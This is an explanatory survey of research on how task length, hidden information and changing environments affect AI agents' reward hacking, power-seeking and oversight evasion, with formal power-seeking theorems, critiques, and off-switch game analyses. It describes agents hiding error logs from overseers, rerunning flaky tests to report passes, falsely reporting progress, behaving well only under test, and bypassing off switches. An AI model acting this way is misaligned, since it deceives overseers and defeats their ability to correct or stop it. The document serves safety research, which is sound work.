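# Which changes in an agent's environment most affect its unsafe behavior

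## Environment assumptions, unsafe behaviors and how effects are measured

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking actions one at a time and responding to the result of each. Most current agents combine a language model, which chooses the next action, with software (a "harness") that carries out the action and returns the result. Developers often train and test agents under simplifying conditions, called environment assumptions: the task is short, the agent can see everything relevant, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it.

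Such assumptions fail in real work, usually several at once, and AI safety researchers want to know which failure leads to the most unsafe behavior. They focus mostly on three behaviors. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Power-seeking means gaining or keeping options, resources or continued operation beyond what the task requires. Oversight evasion means acting so that whoever supervises the agent sees less, is misled or cannot intervene.

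### The basic model

Suppose a shop's website charges some customers twice, and the shop asks an agent to fix the code. The agent can read and edit files and run automated tests. When it stops, the tests run again, and its score is the share that pass.

The environment is everything the agent acts on, here the files, the tests and the machine they sit on. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, and an action is one move, such as changing a line of code. The reward is the number the agent gets back. The overseer is the person or program that judges the agent's work, rewards it or can stop the agent. Here, that role is shared by the tests and an engineer who reads the agent's closing summary and can end the run. The test score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which is that customers pay once and which nobody measures directly.

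The usual formal starting point is the Markov decision process, which the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) writes as (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking that action there. "Markov" means that the current state already contains everything in the past that bears on the future. The last symbol, γ, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. Training looks for behavior that maximizes the expected discounted return, which Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give in its textbook form:

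G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Delaying a reward by ten steps reduces it to about 35% of its immediate value when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and to about 90% when γ is 0.99. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

This model includes two of the assumptions, that the agent observes the state directly and that P and r do not change over time. The third, that episodes are short, comes from how people have used the model. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that when developers train a chatbot on ratings of single replies, the whole process is reduced to one step, in which the chatbot receives a prompt and responds.

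A partially observable process drops the assumption that the agent sees the state. It adds a set of possible observations and a rule Z(o | s, a) for how likely each one is, and the agent receives the observation o instead of s. One observation rarely identifies the state, so the agent has to retain information from earlier ones. A nonstationary process drops the other assumption and lets P and r depend on time. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that including time in the state makes such a process stationary again. If the shop's payment provider switches formats on a schedule the agent cannot see, a modeler can correctly describe the world either as changing or as fixed with a hidden part. An experiment that changes the rules without telling the agent therefore relaxes both assumptions at once.

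### What "horizon" can mean

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, criticize the field for using "long" to describe several different properties. They define a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions needed to complete it, regardless of which agent attempts it. Context length is the amount of text a model can attend to at once. Long-term memory is the whole system's ability to retain information from one step or session to a later one. These properties vary independently. A harness can help a model with a short context complete a long task by summarizing earlier steps, though the summaries might omit an important instruction. A model with a very long context may still start each session with no information from earlier ones.

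Task length can also be measured by how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the task duration, for a human expert, at which the agent should succeed with a given reliability, commonly 50%. METR (2026) explains that the 50% horizon is the amount of human labor the agent can replace half the time. People regularly misread it as the time an agent can work alone, but agents that succeed are usually much faster than people. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for software and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen.

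*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) separates the horizon a task requires from the number of steps a run actually takes, since repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. A step count may also reveal little about what happened in a run. In one of the paper's cases, an agent in a simulated office had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, and only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent.

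Horizon can also mean the optimization horizon, which is how far ahead training makes the agent seek reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a training method, uses this meaning. Setting γ = 0 gives an effective horizon of one step, however long the task runs. An agent trained that way can still carry out long tasks, because an overseer can reward each step for how useful it looks for later ones. Suppose the repair agent also writes some of the tests. If training credits the writing of a test with the score the code later earns on it, training favors easy tests. Crediting each step only on its own removes that pressure without shortening the task.

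### Who cannot see what

Partial observability means that someone lacks part of the relevant information, and it matters a great deal whether that is the agent or the human. The repair agent may have no access to the payment records and have to guess why the double charges happen. Or the agent may see everything while the engineer sees only a ten-line summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the second case, with an agent that observes the full state and a human who gives feedback based on only part of it. In the paper's example, an agent installs software and can send error messages to a place where nobody looks. If the human takes a clean log to mean the installation succeeded, the feedback rewards hiding the errors.

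Reducing observability can therefore make unsafe behavior more or less likely, depending on who loses access to what. An overseer who can't see the error log is easier for the agent to evade, whereas an agent that can't see the test files can no longer reward hack by writing code that fits only those tests. Both changes make an environment "partially observable", so a study that reports only that label doesn't give readers enough information to predict the effect.

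### What changes, and what is merely random

Nonstationarity covers at least four situations. The world may change, as when a software library that the shop's program relies on gets an update halfway through the repair. The goal may change, as when the engineer decides that speed now matters more than support for old browsers. Teammates may change their behavior, which is a change in the environment for any one agent. The formal model for several agents acting together is a Markov game, which has joint actions and a reward function for each agent. Finally, the agent itself may change, through further training or the notes it accumulates.

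Most deployed agents change through the notes they gather, even while the model stays fixed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) treats the text an agent has gathered as evidence that can expire. If an agent notes on Monday that the payment test is broken and can be ignored, the note is useful until a colleague repairs the test on Tuesday. After that, it leads the agent to ignore a valid check. Run and Ding sort changes by what changes, how the change unfolds (suddenly, gradually, or with old conditions coming back) and how visible it is to the agent.

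The timing of a change also matters. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish changes that occur between training and use from those that occur during the agent's ongoing work, and an agent may face both. Distribution shift, meaning a gap between the situations an agent trained on and those it later meets, can occur without any change during the run. They also list five components that can change: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the world responds, and the reward. In the benchmarks they reviewed and in their own small grid-world experiments, the ranking of learning methods depended on which component changed, and no method was best in every case. They measured performance, not safety, but the same caution applies to safety, since an agent that behaves well after a change of tools may not behave well after a change of goal.

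Predictability is a separate dimension, because an environment can be fully visible and unchanging but still random. For example, a "flaky" test might fail at random one time in five, with the odds staying constant. Models of agent tasks sometimes rule out this randomness; *AgentGym-RL* (2025), for instance, assumes that each action has exactly one possible result. Randomness could matter for safety because the repair agent could rerun a flaky test until it passes and then report the pass. The agent can't tell whether a test failed by chance or from a hidden cause, and only the person who built the environment knows which it is.

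### Scoring the three behaviors

Researchers define reward hacking differently, so a run may count as reward hacking under one definition but not another. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which a proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions partly at random, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. Any useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, and the practical question is whether a given agent will hack it.

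*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead measures reward hacking against a baseline. The proxy must track the true reward under ordinary behavior, and an agent hacks the proxy when it earns less true reward than ordinary behavior did. In a traffic example, the proxy is average speed, the true aim is short commutes, and the baseline is typical human driving. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) uses the gap between true and proxy reward for each output, and describes a scale that runs from padding an answer to please a judge to rewriting tests.

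Tests of finished agents mostly count acts. The exploit rate is the share of runs in which a test records at least one act of reward hacking. If the repair agent opens a file with the expected answers but then fixes the bug properly, an exploit count may include that run. The baseline definition does not, because customers got what they needed. The rate also depends on the threshold for counting a run. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faulty systems, a language model gives each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A run counts as an attempt at a score of 0.3 and as an exploit at 0.85. Attempts include acts such as probing for solution files, which mostly do not affect the outcome. A successful exploit must also earn the award for the task. The same runs therefore have different rates of attempts, exploits and successful exploits.

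Power-seeking is hard to measure with a single number because someone has to decide what access the task requires. The repair agent may need permission to restart the payment service, but it does not need a second administrator account that remains after the job ends. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by setting up one clear opportunity and counting how often the agent takes it. For example, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small grid world with a button that disables the off-switch.

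For oversight evasion, Lang and colleagues supply a formal score, the overestimation error:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

G is the true return of a run, and G_obs is the return the human would expect from what they saw. If the engineer believes a repair is worth 9 and it is worth 4, the error is 5. An honest agent also gets a positive error if its work happens to look better than it is, so Lang and colleagues measure how far the average error rises above that of a reference policy. Experimenters who cannot measure beliefs can compare how the agent behaves when watched and when unwatched, or count false statements in its reports.

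The categories overlap, so different studies could classify the same behavior differently. For example, an agent that edits the script enforcing its own time limit may have gained reward, running time and freedom from interruption all at once.

### Isolating an effect

To measure the effect of one assumption, an experimenter changes it and holds everything else fixed, including the model, instructions, tools, tasks and scoring rule. The simplest way to report the effect is as a difference in percentage points. Rises in the exploit rate from 2% to 6% and from 20% to 24% are both 4 points, although the first triples the rate and the second increases it by a fifth. The strength of the evidence for either rise depends on the sample size. With 50 runs per condition, 2% and 6% are one run and three runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

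Runs that share memory are also not independent observations. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play series of text games while keeping their memory of earlier games. The models often needed several games to discover the planted cheat, and a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. The effective sample size of twenty such series is therefore closer to twenty than to the total number of games.

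Task length is the hardest factor to isolate because it has several confounds, meaning other factors that change with it and could explain the result instead.

Longer tasks are usually harder. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, every model hacked far more often on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, which were grouped by ambiguity rather than length. The size of that gap is uncertain because there were only 9 ambiguous problems against 145 clear ones. Models that solved more problems also hacked less, but *EvilGenie* could not rule out that the hacking had merely moved to harder tasks. Difficulty depends on the model, so a fixed set of tasks becomes easier with each generation of models.

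Longer tasks are also harder for both people and the agent to check. Farquhar and colleagues note that longer tasks give an agent more chances to tamper with oversight tools and lead to states that people know less well. In the task chains that *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses to vary length, only the later steps have results that the agent cannot verify.

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to cheat, so the share of runs with at least one cheat can rise even if the agent is no more inclined to cheat at any given step. If the chance of cheating is a constant 1% per step, the chance of at least one cheat in n steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten steps and 63% for a hundred. The 63% is the relevant figure for a company deciding whether to let an agent run overnight, but showing that long tasks make agents behave worse requires a rate per step or per opportunity.

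Using the observed length of runs adds another confound, because errors lengthen runs. A link between long runs and bad conduct may show only that agents that struggle have longer runs and also behave worse. A cleaner design keeps the bug the same and varies how many identical copies of it the agent has to fix. Even then, the agent may be reacting to unfamiliarity, since a changed environment is usually less familiar. This confound affects tests of every assumption, not just length.

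### Why rates from different tests do not rank

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, advises against pooling reward-hacking rates. It recommends that each report state what counts as one unit, whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, what rule defined an exploit, and whether the behavior persists after the loophole is closed. Tests differ on all of these points, so the published numbers can't simply be ranked by size. Tests also differ in whether an honest solution exists. On an impossible task every passing answer is a cheat, so the rate does not measure a preference for cheating over honest work.

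Differences between conditions within a test are easier to compare across tests than raw rates, since the model, tasks and scoring rule are held constant. Their size still depends on how much the environment was changed. An experimenter who hides every log will find a larger effect than one who hides a few lines, and there is no common unit for comparing ten extra steps with one hidden log file. The most direct comparison would vary two assumptions in the same test, with the same model and scoring, each by an amount that occurs in actual use. Where no such test exists, the direction of an effect and its recurrence in unrelated settings are better guides than its size in any one setting.

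## Theory on long horizons, uncertain futures and power-seeking

Theorists can isolate one assumption more cleanly than experimenters. In work on power-seeking, they have mostly varied the discount factor γ, and much less often what the agent can observe or whether its environment changes.

The theory grew out of instrumental convergence, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. Some means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of goals, so agents with very different goals may all pursue them. For example, if someone switches off the shop's repair agent, it can't fix the double charges, speed up the website or tidy the code.

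### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into a set of theorems. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and represent a goal by a reward function R that gives each state a number. The power of a state s is then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of s, the largest discounted return that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) can earn starting there. E is an average over reward functions, weighted by their probability. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The weights on later steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a weighted average per step. Without that factor, the value would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

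Suppose all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there, the POWER is 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. Turner and colleagues also work out a case in which the agent can visit a second state but must return at once. There, POWER falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ goes from 0 to 1, because the agent can collect the second reward only every other step. A longer horizon can therefore lower a state's POWER, because it gives more weight to options that last.

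An action seeks POWER, compared with another action, if it leads on average to states with more POWER. This definition covers more than gaining options beyond what the task requires. For example, a repair agent that backs up a file before editing it is seeking POWER, even though most engineers would want it to make the backup.

### The symmetry argument

The theorems are about how many reward functions favor each option. Suppose that going right gives the agent a copy of every future it could have by going left, plus some extra ones, where "copy" means that relabeling the states turns one set of futures into the other. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes right strictly better. Each reward function that favors left therefore has its own partner that favors right, so those favoring right can't be in the minority. Turner and colleagues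 compare this to a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function, which the side with more options never loses. "Most" here means only that right at least ties every such vote and, when the extra futures are worth having, strictly wins some.

This result holds for every γ from 0 to 1, but few environments contain such exact copies. A second theorem needs much less symmetry but applies only at γ = 1, where the long-run average reward is all that counts. The agent's route then doesn't matter, and its options are the states or cycles in which it can stay forever. Shutdown is just one such state, while staying on usually leaves several within reach, so most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, turning toward the ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while the other directions leave thousands of possible endings.

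Turner and colleagues proved less for γ slightly below 1 than for γ = 1. POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They did not establish how often such an action is also optimal when γ is near 1. They conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

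That gap matters because moving to the more powerful state is sometimes less likely to be optimal. In a counterexample with uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 1, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The move to the less powerful state is optimal with probability two thirds.

### A worked example: shutdown or the hub

This example is an illustration, not a published result. An agent has two possible first moves. It can enter a shutdown state, or it can go to a hub and from there to any one of three end states. Once it enters the shutdown state or an end state, it stays there for good. Each of these five states has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent knows all five rewards.

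Shutdown earns a reward X at every step. The hub route earns the hub reward H once and then M, the best of the three end rewards, at every later step, for a weighted average of (1 − γ)H + γM. When γ is near 0, the agent is effectively comparing H with X, and about half of all reward functions favor the hub. When γ is near 1, it is effectively comparing M with X. Each of the four lasting states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are reached through the hub, so about three quarters of reward functions favor it. In between, the share is 1/2 + γ/4, which gives 62.5% at γ = 0.5 and 72.5% at γ = 0.9.

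The POWER of the hub is 3/4 and that of shutdown is 1/2, whatever γ is. Lengthening the horizon increases the influence of the agent's power at the hub on its first move, without increasing that power.

Now suppose the agent knows none of the rewards at the start and learns them on reaching the hub. It can compare only expected values. Shutdown is worth 1/2, and with γ near 1 the hub is worth about 3/4, the expected best of three draws. The agent therefore always goes to the hub, even in the quarter of cases where shutdown would have been best. This holds for any γ above 0, but the advantage is only γ/4, so a small penalty for reaching the hub would cancel it for a short-horizon agent. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of postponing a choice until one knows more. The result also depends on the agent not knowing the shutdown reward, X. An agent that knew only X from the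 start would choose the hub only when X was below 3/4, so it would again go there in three quarters of cases.

Lasting ignorance has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent again knows all the rewards, but the hub has three identical doors, so it can never tell which end state lies behind which. It has to pick at random, so the hub route is worth the average of the three end rewards, not the best of them. The average of three randomly drawn rewards is as likely to fall below a fourth as above it, so the share drops to one half for every γ.

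A researcher could describe both changes as partial observability, but one raises the share from three quarters to all and the other lowers it to one half. The effect depends on whether the agent will be able to tell its options apart by the time it has to choose. If it never can, a long horizon has no effect on the share.

Ignorance of how the environment works also reduces an agent's power. Turner and colleagues describe a world with five end states, two of which can be reached only by finding one action among an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the start, an agent that has found three of the end states has 3/4, and one that knows the whole map has 5/6. The first move that seeks the most power is left for an agent with partial knowledge, which knows of two end states there, but right for an agent with full knowledge, because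 there are three on that side.

Option value can also make agents safer. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) models a game in which the human tells the agent its objective only after the agent has started acting. The agent does best by maximizing its expected performance over the objectives it might plausibly receive. A factory robot then has a reason not to break expensive equipment, since its objective may require that equipment. The same reasoning can give the robot a reason to stay switched on. This incentive changes when the human's decision to press the switch is evidence about the objective, as in the off-switch game model.

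### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and colleagues acknowledge two main limits: their theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, while trained agents are rarely optimal and most real tasks are only partly observable. Later work has made more progress on extending the results to suboptimal agents than to partly observable tasks.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if rearranging its inputs, such as the rewards, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six orders, and a fruit is the best in the other four. In general, if n different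 rearrangements each redirect the agent from A to B, then at least n times as many inputs lead to B as to A. For the hub this gives three to one, which agrees with the three quarters above.

The condition is very broad. Even a procedure that picks a final outcome at random meets it, despite having no goal. The condition does exclude a procedure that always chooses the same thing regardless of the reward.

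Turner and Tadepalli also in effect compare short and long horizons directly. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions. Suppose only "down" keeps the player alive. If the agent chooses its first action by a reward for the action itself, the reward settings that favor one of the four fatal actions outnumber those that favor "down" by at least four to one. If it instead chooses by a reward for the situation it eventually reaches, most settings favor "down", because a living player can reach many more situations.

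An agent also has to be able to reach those situations. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never got out of the game's first room, so no choice of reward could have redirected it to another room. Turner and Tadepalli suggested that better training methods would be more retargetable. In their view, the agents of 2022 were harmless because they lacked the skill to keep themselves running, although the incentive to do so already existed.

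Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study agents whose goals have been shaped by training. They give the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that experience equally well, and when experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. Krakovna and Kramar assume training picks at random among all the goals that fit. They then consider the agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down and it can reach none of the states it saw in training.

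Training has not constrained the rewards of these unfamiliar states, so swapping the reward of shutdown with that of another reachable state gives a goal that fits the training data equally well. If there are n states for which the agent's expected number of visits, discounted by γ, can exceed one, at least n/(n + 1) of the fitting goals lead it to avoid shutdown. A state k steps away, in which the agent can then remain, meets this condition if γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ) > 1. That includes states up to 22 steps away when γ is 0.9 and up to 459 steps away when γ is 0.99. A longer horizon therefore raises n, but nine such states already bring the share to at least 90%, so further states can add little.

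The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that shutdown gives its reward only once and no reward is negative. In the model of Turner and colleagues, shutdown gives its reward forever. If it gave the reward only once in the hub example, the share favoring the hub would approach 100% rather than 75% as γ approached 1. An agent that received a small penalty for every step, a common way to encourage speed, would have a reason to stop that the theorem leaves out. The second assumption is that the distribution shift is complete. A repair agent that moves from a test server to a live one still encounters many familiar states, and its training constrains what it does in them.

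### What critics dispute

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to study the same question. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, with no later decisions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever their consequences, as in the example of the hub with identical doors. A bias appears once there are later choices. Suppose Sia is offered a prize each day for many days, and can either take it or wait for the next. She compares today's prize with the best of all the later ones, so she will probably wait.

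Gallow thus agrees that randomly chosen desires favor acts that allow more choices later, but he disagrees about how much follows from this. A bias toward an outcome can still leave it very unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either. An act that allows more choices can also make survival less likely. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette that offers the same choice again if she lives. If she commits to a whole plan in advance, she will probably play, because far more plans begin with playing.

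He also separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, yet few try to become billionaires, because trying takes too much time and effort and would probably fail. Models like that of Turner and colleagues can leave out such drawbacks when they reward only outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π may not want to stop to seize more computers. This objection doesn't undermine the hub example, since each route could have its own reward without changing the count of three to one, but it does make it harder to extend the example to real resources.

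Other philosophers have made similar points. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence, but notes that it predicts nothing in the many situations where no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options. The idea is more likely to be predictive for agents that have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential risk requires a much stronger claim than the theorems establish. Gallow accepts a bias toward keeping one's present goals for many decisions, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires it.

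These objections are mostly about whether power-seeking is *probable*. They are much weaker against the claim that, in a given environment with lasting options, a longer horizon makes power-seeking *more* probable.

### Hidden and changing environments

Formal results on power-seeking in partially observable environments seem to be scarce. Turner and colleagues left the subject to future work. Turner and Tadepalli's main theorem does not require a finite environment, but they did not see how to apply it to partially observable processes with infinitely many states. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking. The list consists of optimal policies under symmetry assumptions, learned goals that fit the training data, and small grid worlds, and does not mention partially observable environments.

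Part of the difficulty is technical. The usual way to analyze an agent that can't see the state is to treat its beliefs, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible state, as a new kind of state. There are usually infinitely many possible beliefs, but the original theorems assume finitely many states.

Nonstationary environments raise a similar problem. If a theorist models change by including time in the state, the agent can never return to a state while the time variable keeps increasing. The theorem for γ = 1 depends on states the agent can stay in, or cycles it can repeat, indefinitely. It still applies if the changes eventually stop or repeat on a fixed schedule. None of these results covers changes that the agent cannot foresee.

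The hub example suggests that such changes could give the agent either more or less reason to keep its options open, so knowing only that the environment changes is not enough to predict which. With n end states behind the hub and γ near 1, the share of reward functions that favor the hub is n/(n + 1). With three end states, the share is 75%. It falls to 50% if the agent knows that two of them will disappear before it arrives, and rises to 90% if it knows that six more will open up.

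### The case against long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue for prohibiting developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" because of the length of their horizon. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen described such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize reward far into the future.

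In Cohen's argument, developers tell the agent to maximize its reward, and at some point they withhold some of it. A capable enough agent could earn more by taking control of whatever supplies the reward and then preventing people from interfering. Cohen assumes that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, gathers information whenever it is worth the effort, can't rule out in advance that tampering with the reward signal would increase its reward, and can test this with little effort. The agent must also have some way to succeed. Uncertainty matters as well as the horizon, because the agent experiments with its reward signal to find out what increases its reward.

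The horizon matters most once the agent controls its reward. The agent can then gain more only by making interruption less likely, and according to Cohen it can always reduce that probability further by spending more energy. Another calculation, again only an illustration, shows that an agent with a short horizon would gain little from making itself secure. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step, with a probability q at each step that someone stops it for good. With discount factor γ, its expected return is 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)). Cutting q from 1% to 0.1% raises this return by about 8% when γ is 0.9, but makes it 5.5 times as large when γ is 0.999.

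Cohen's alternative shortens the horizon. He proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and tries to maximize reward only within the current episode, which ends before anyone opens the door. Even if the agent understood its effects on the outside world, it would have no incentive to bring them about. The drawback is that it can't interact quickly with the economy. MONA, the training method that limits the optimization horizon to single steps, relies on similar reasoning.

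Cohen and colleagues also doubt that tests would reveal the danger. Cohen argues that an agent that can recognize a test has a reason to behave well until its developers release it, so a method of tricking agents into revealing themselves could work for years and then fail on the first agent that recognizes the trick. If he is right, good behavior in tests is weak evidence about agents that can recognize tests, though it remains informative about agents that can't.

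The argument has gaps. Cohen acknowledges that harm doesn't follow from the definition alone, since harmless long-term planners could exist in theory, though nobody knows how to build them. The argument also depends on whether an agent trained on reward ends up seeking it. Turner and Tadepalli caution that it may not, because reward changes the network during training but doesn't guarantee what the network will pursue in new situations. Gallow's point about trade-offs applies too, so much depends on the assumption that an agent can take control and would lose little by doing so.

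Proposals to regulate agents by length don't all use the same measure. *Position* (2025) argues for rules based on an agent's sequences of autonomous actions, a measure closer to task length than to the optimization horizon. Such a rule could cover an agent that runs unattended for days but was rewarded for each step separately in training, and so isn't a long-term planning agent in Cohen's sense.

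## Theory on overseers who cannot see everything

The power-seeking theorems treat shutdown as just another state the agent can enter or avoid. They don't model the person who can shut the agent down, who may know something the agent doesn't. Including that person in the model can remove the agent's incentive to resist shutdown, but only under strong assumptions about what the person knows.

### The off-switch game

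In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study an assistant considering a single action. The action is worth U to a person, who knows U, but the assistant doesn't know it. The assistant can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the assistant off. Both get the same payoff, so the assistant has no goal except her benefit.

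Suppose the shop's repair agent wants to install a patch. It believes the patch has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the shop and a 20% chance of costing it 20. Installing the patch at once is worth 4 on average. Asking the engineer is worth 8, because she blocks the patch in exactly the cases where it would do harm. The difference of 4 is the agent's incentive to leave the switch alone. In general, that incentive is

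Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U. A rational, fully informed person allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative, so Δ can't fall below zero. It is strictly positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could turn out either way, even if it is 99% sure the action is good. Her answer is free information about the sign of U.

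This result requires her answer to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the assistant would do at least as well by deciding for itself whether to act or shut down. The assistant must also be uncertain about U. If it is sure, it gains nothing by asking her and loses something if she might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch.

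For a person who makes some mistakes, and an assistant whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which her willingness to allow the action rises with U, and C is the event that she overrides the assistant's best guess. Asking is more favorable when the assistant is more uncertain and when the person responds more sharply to what is at stake. But designers can't simply make the assistant as uncertain as possible, because in the calculations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an assistant more uncertain than its evidence justifies produces less value. The loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose among.

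The result can also fail if the assistant is wrong about the person's rationality or values. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Ryan Carey showing that such an assistant can keep resisting correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the result also depends on the person's answer being the assistant's only source of information about U. If the assistant could learn U some other way, it might disable the switch, find out U, and then decide for itself.

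### Asking someone who knows less

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the rational person and the shared payoff but drops the assumption that she knows everything relevant. She and the assistant each make a private observation before the assistant decides whether to ask.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains code written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The payoffs for running it are:

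| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code on the new system just fails to delete the files.

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from the request. On version 1.0 the average payoff of saying yes is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2, so she agrees. The average payoff over all four combinations is +1.

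Her answers are right for modern code but wrong for legacy code on both versions. She refuses to let legacy code run on version 1.0, where it would earn 3, and allows it on version 2.0, where it loses 1. Asking about legacy code therefore earns −1/2 on average, while running it without asking earns +1. The assistant does best by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. This earns (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other plan does as well.

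The assistant bypasses the switch even though it has exactly her goals and she makes the best decision she can with her information. If it could tell her which code it had, she could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and always asking would again be optimal.

The general result applies when one player's observation is redundant, meaning that the other player's observation already contains all of its information about the state. Some optimal plan then has the assistant always ask if the assistant's observation is the redundant one, and never ask if the person's is. Neither player has to know the whole state. In the original game, the assistant's observation is redundant because the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't.

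Garber and colleagues show with counterexamples that telling the person more, or the assistant less, does not always make the assistant ask more.

In one example, the operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Code A earns +1, −2 and +3 on them respectively, and code B earns −5, +3 and +3. If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, she refuses to run code on 1.0 and 1.1 and agrees on 2.0. The assistant then does best by always asking her, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the best plan has her also agree on 1.1, where code B earns +3. But code A loses 2 there, so her answers become worse for code A, and the assistant runs it without asking. The average payoff rises to 4/3, and the assistant asks half as often.

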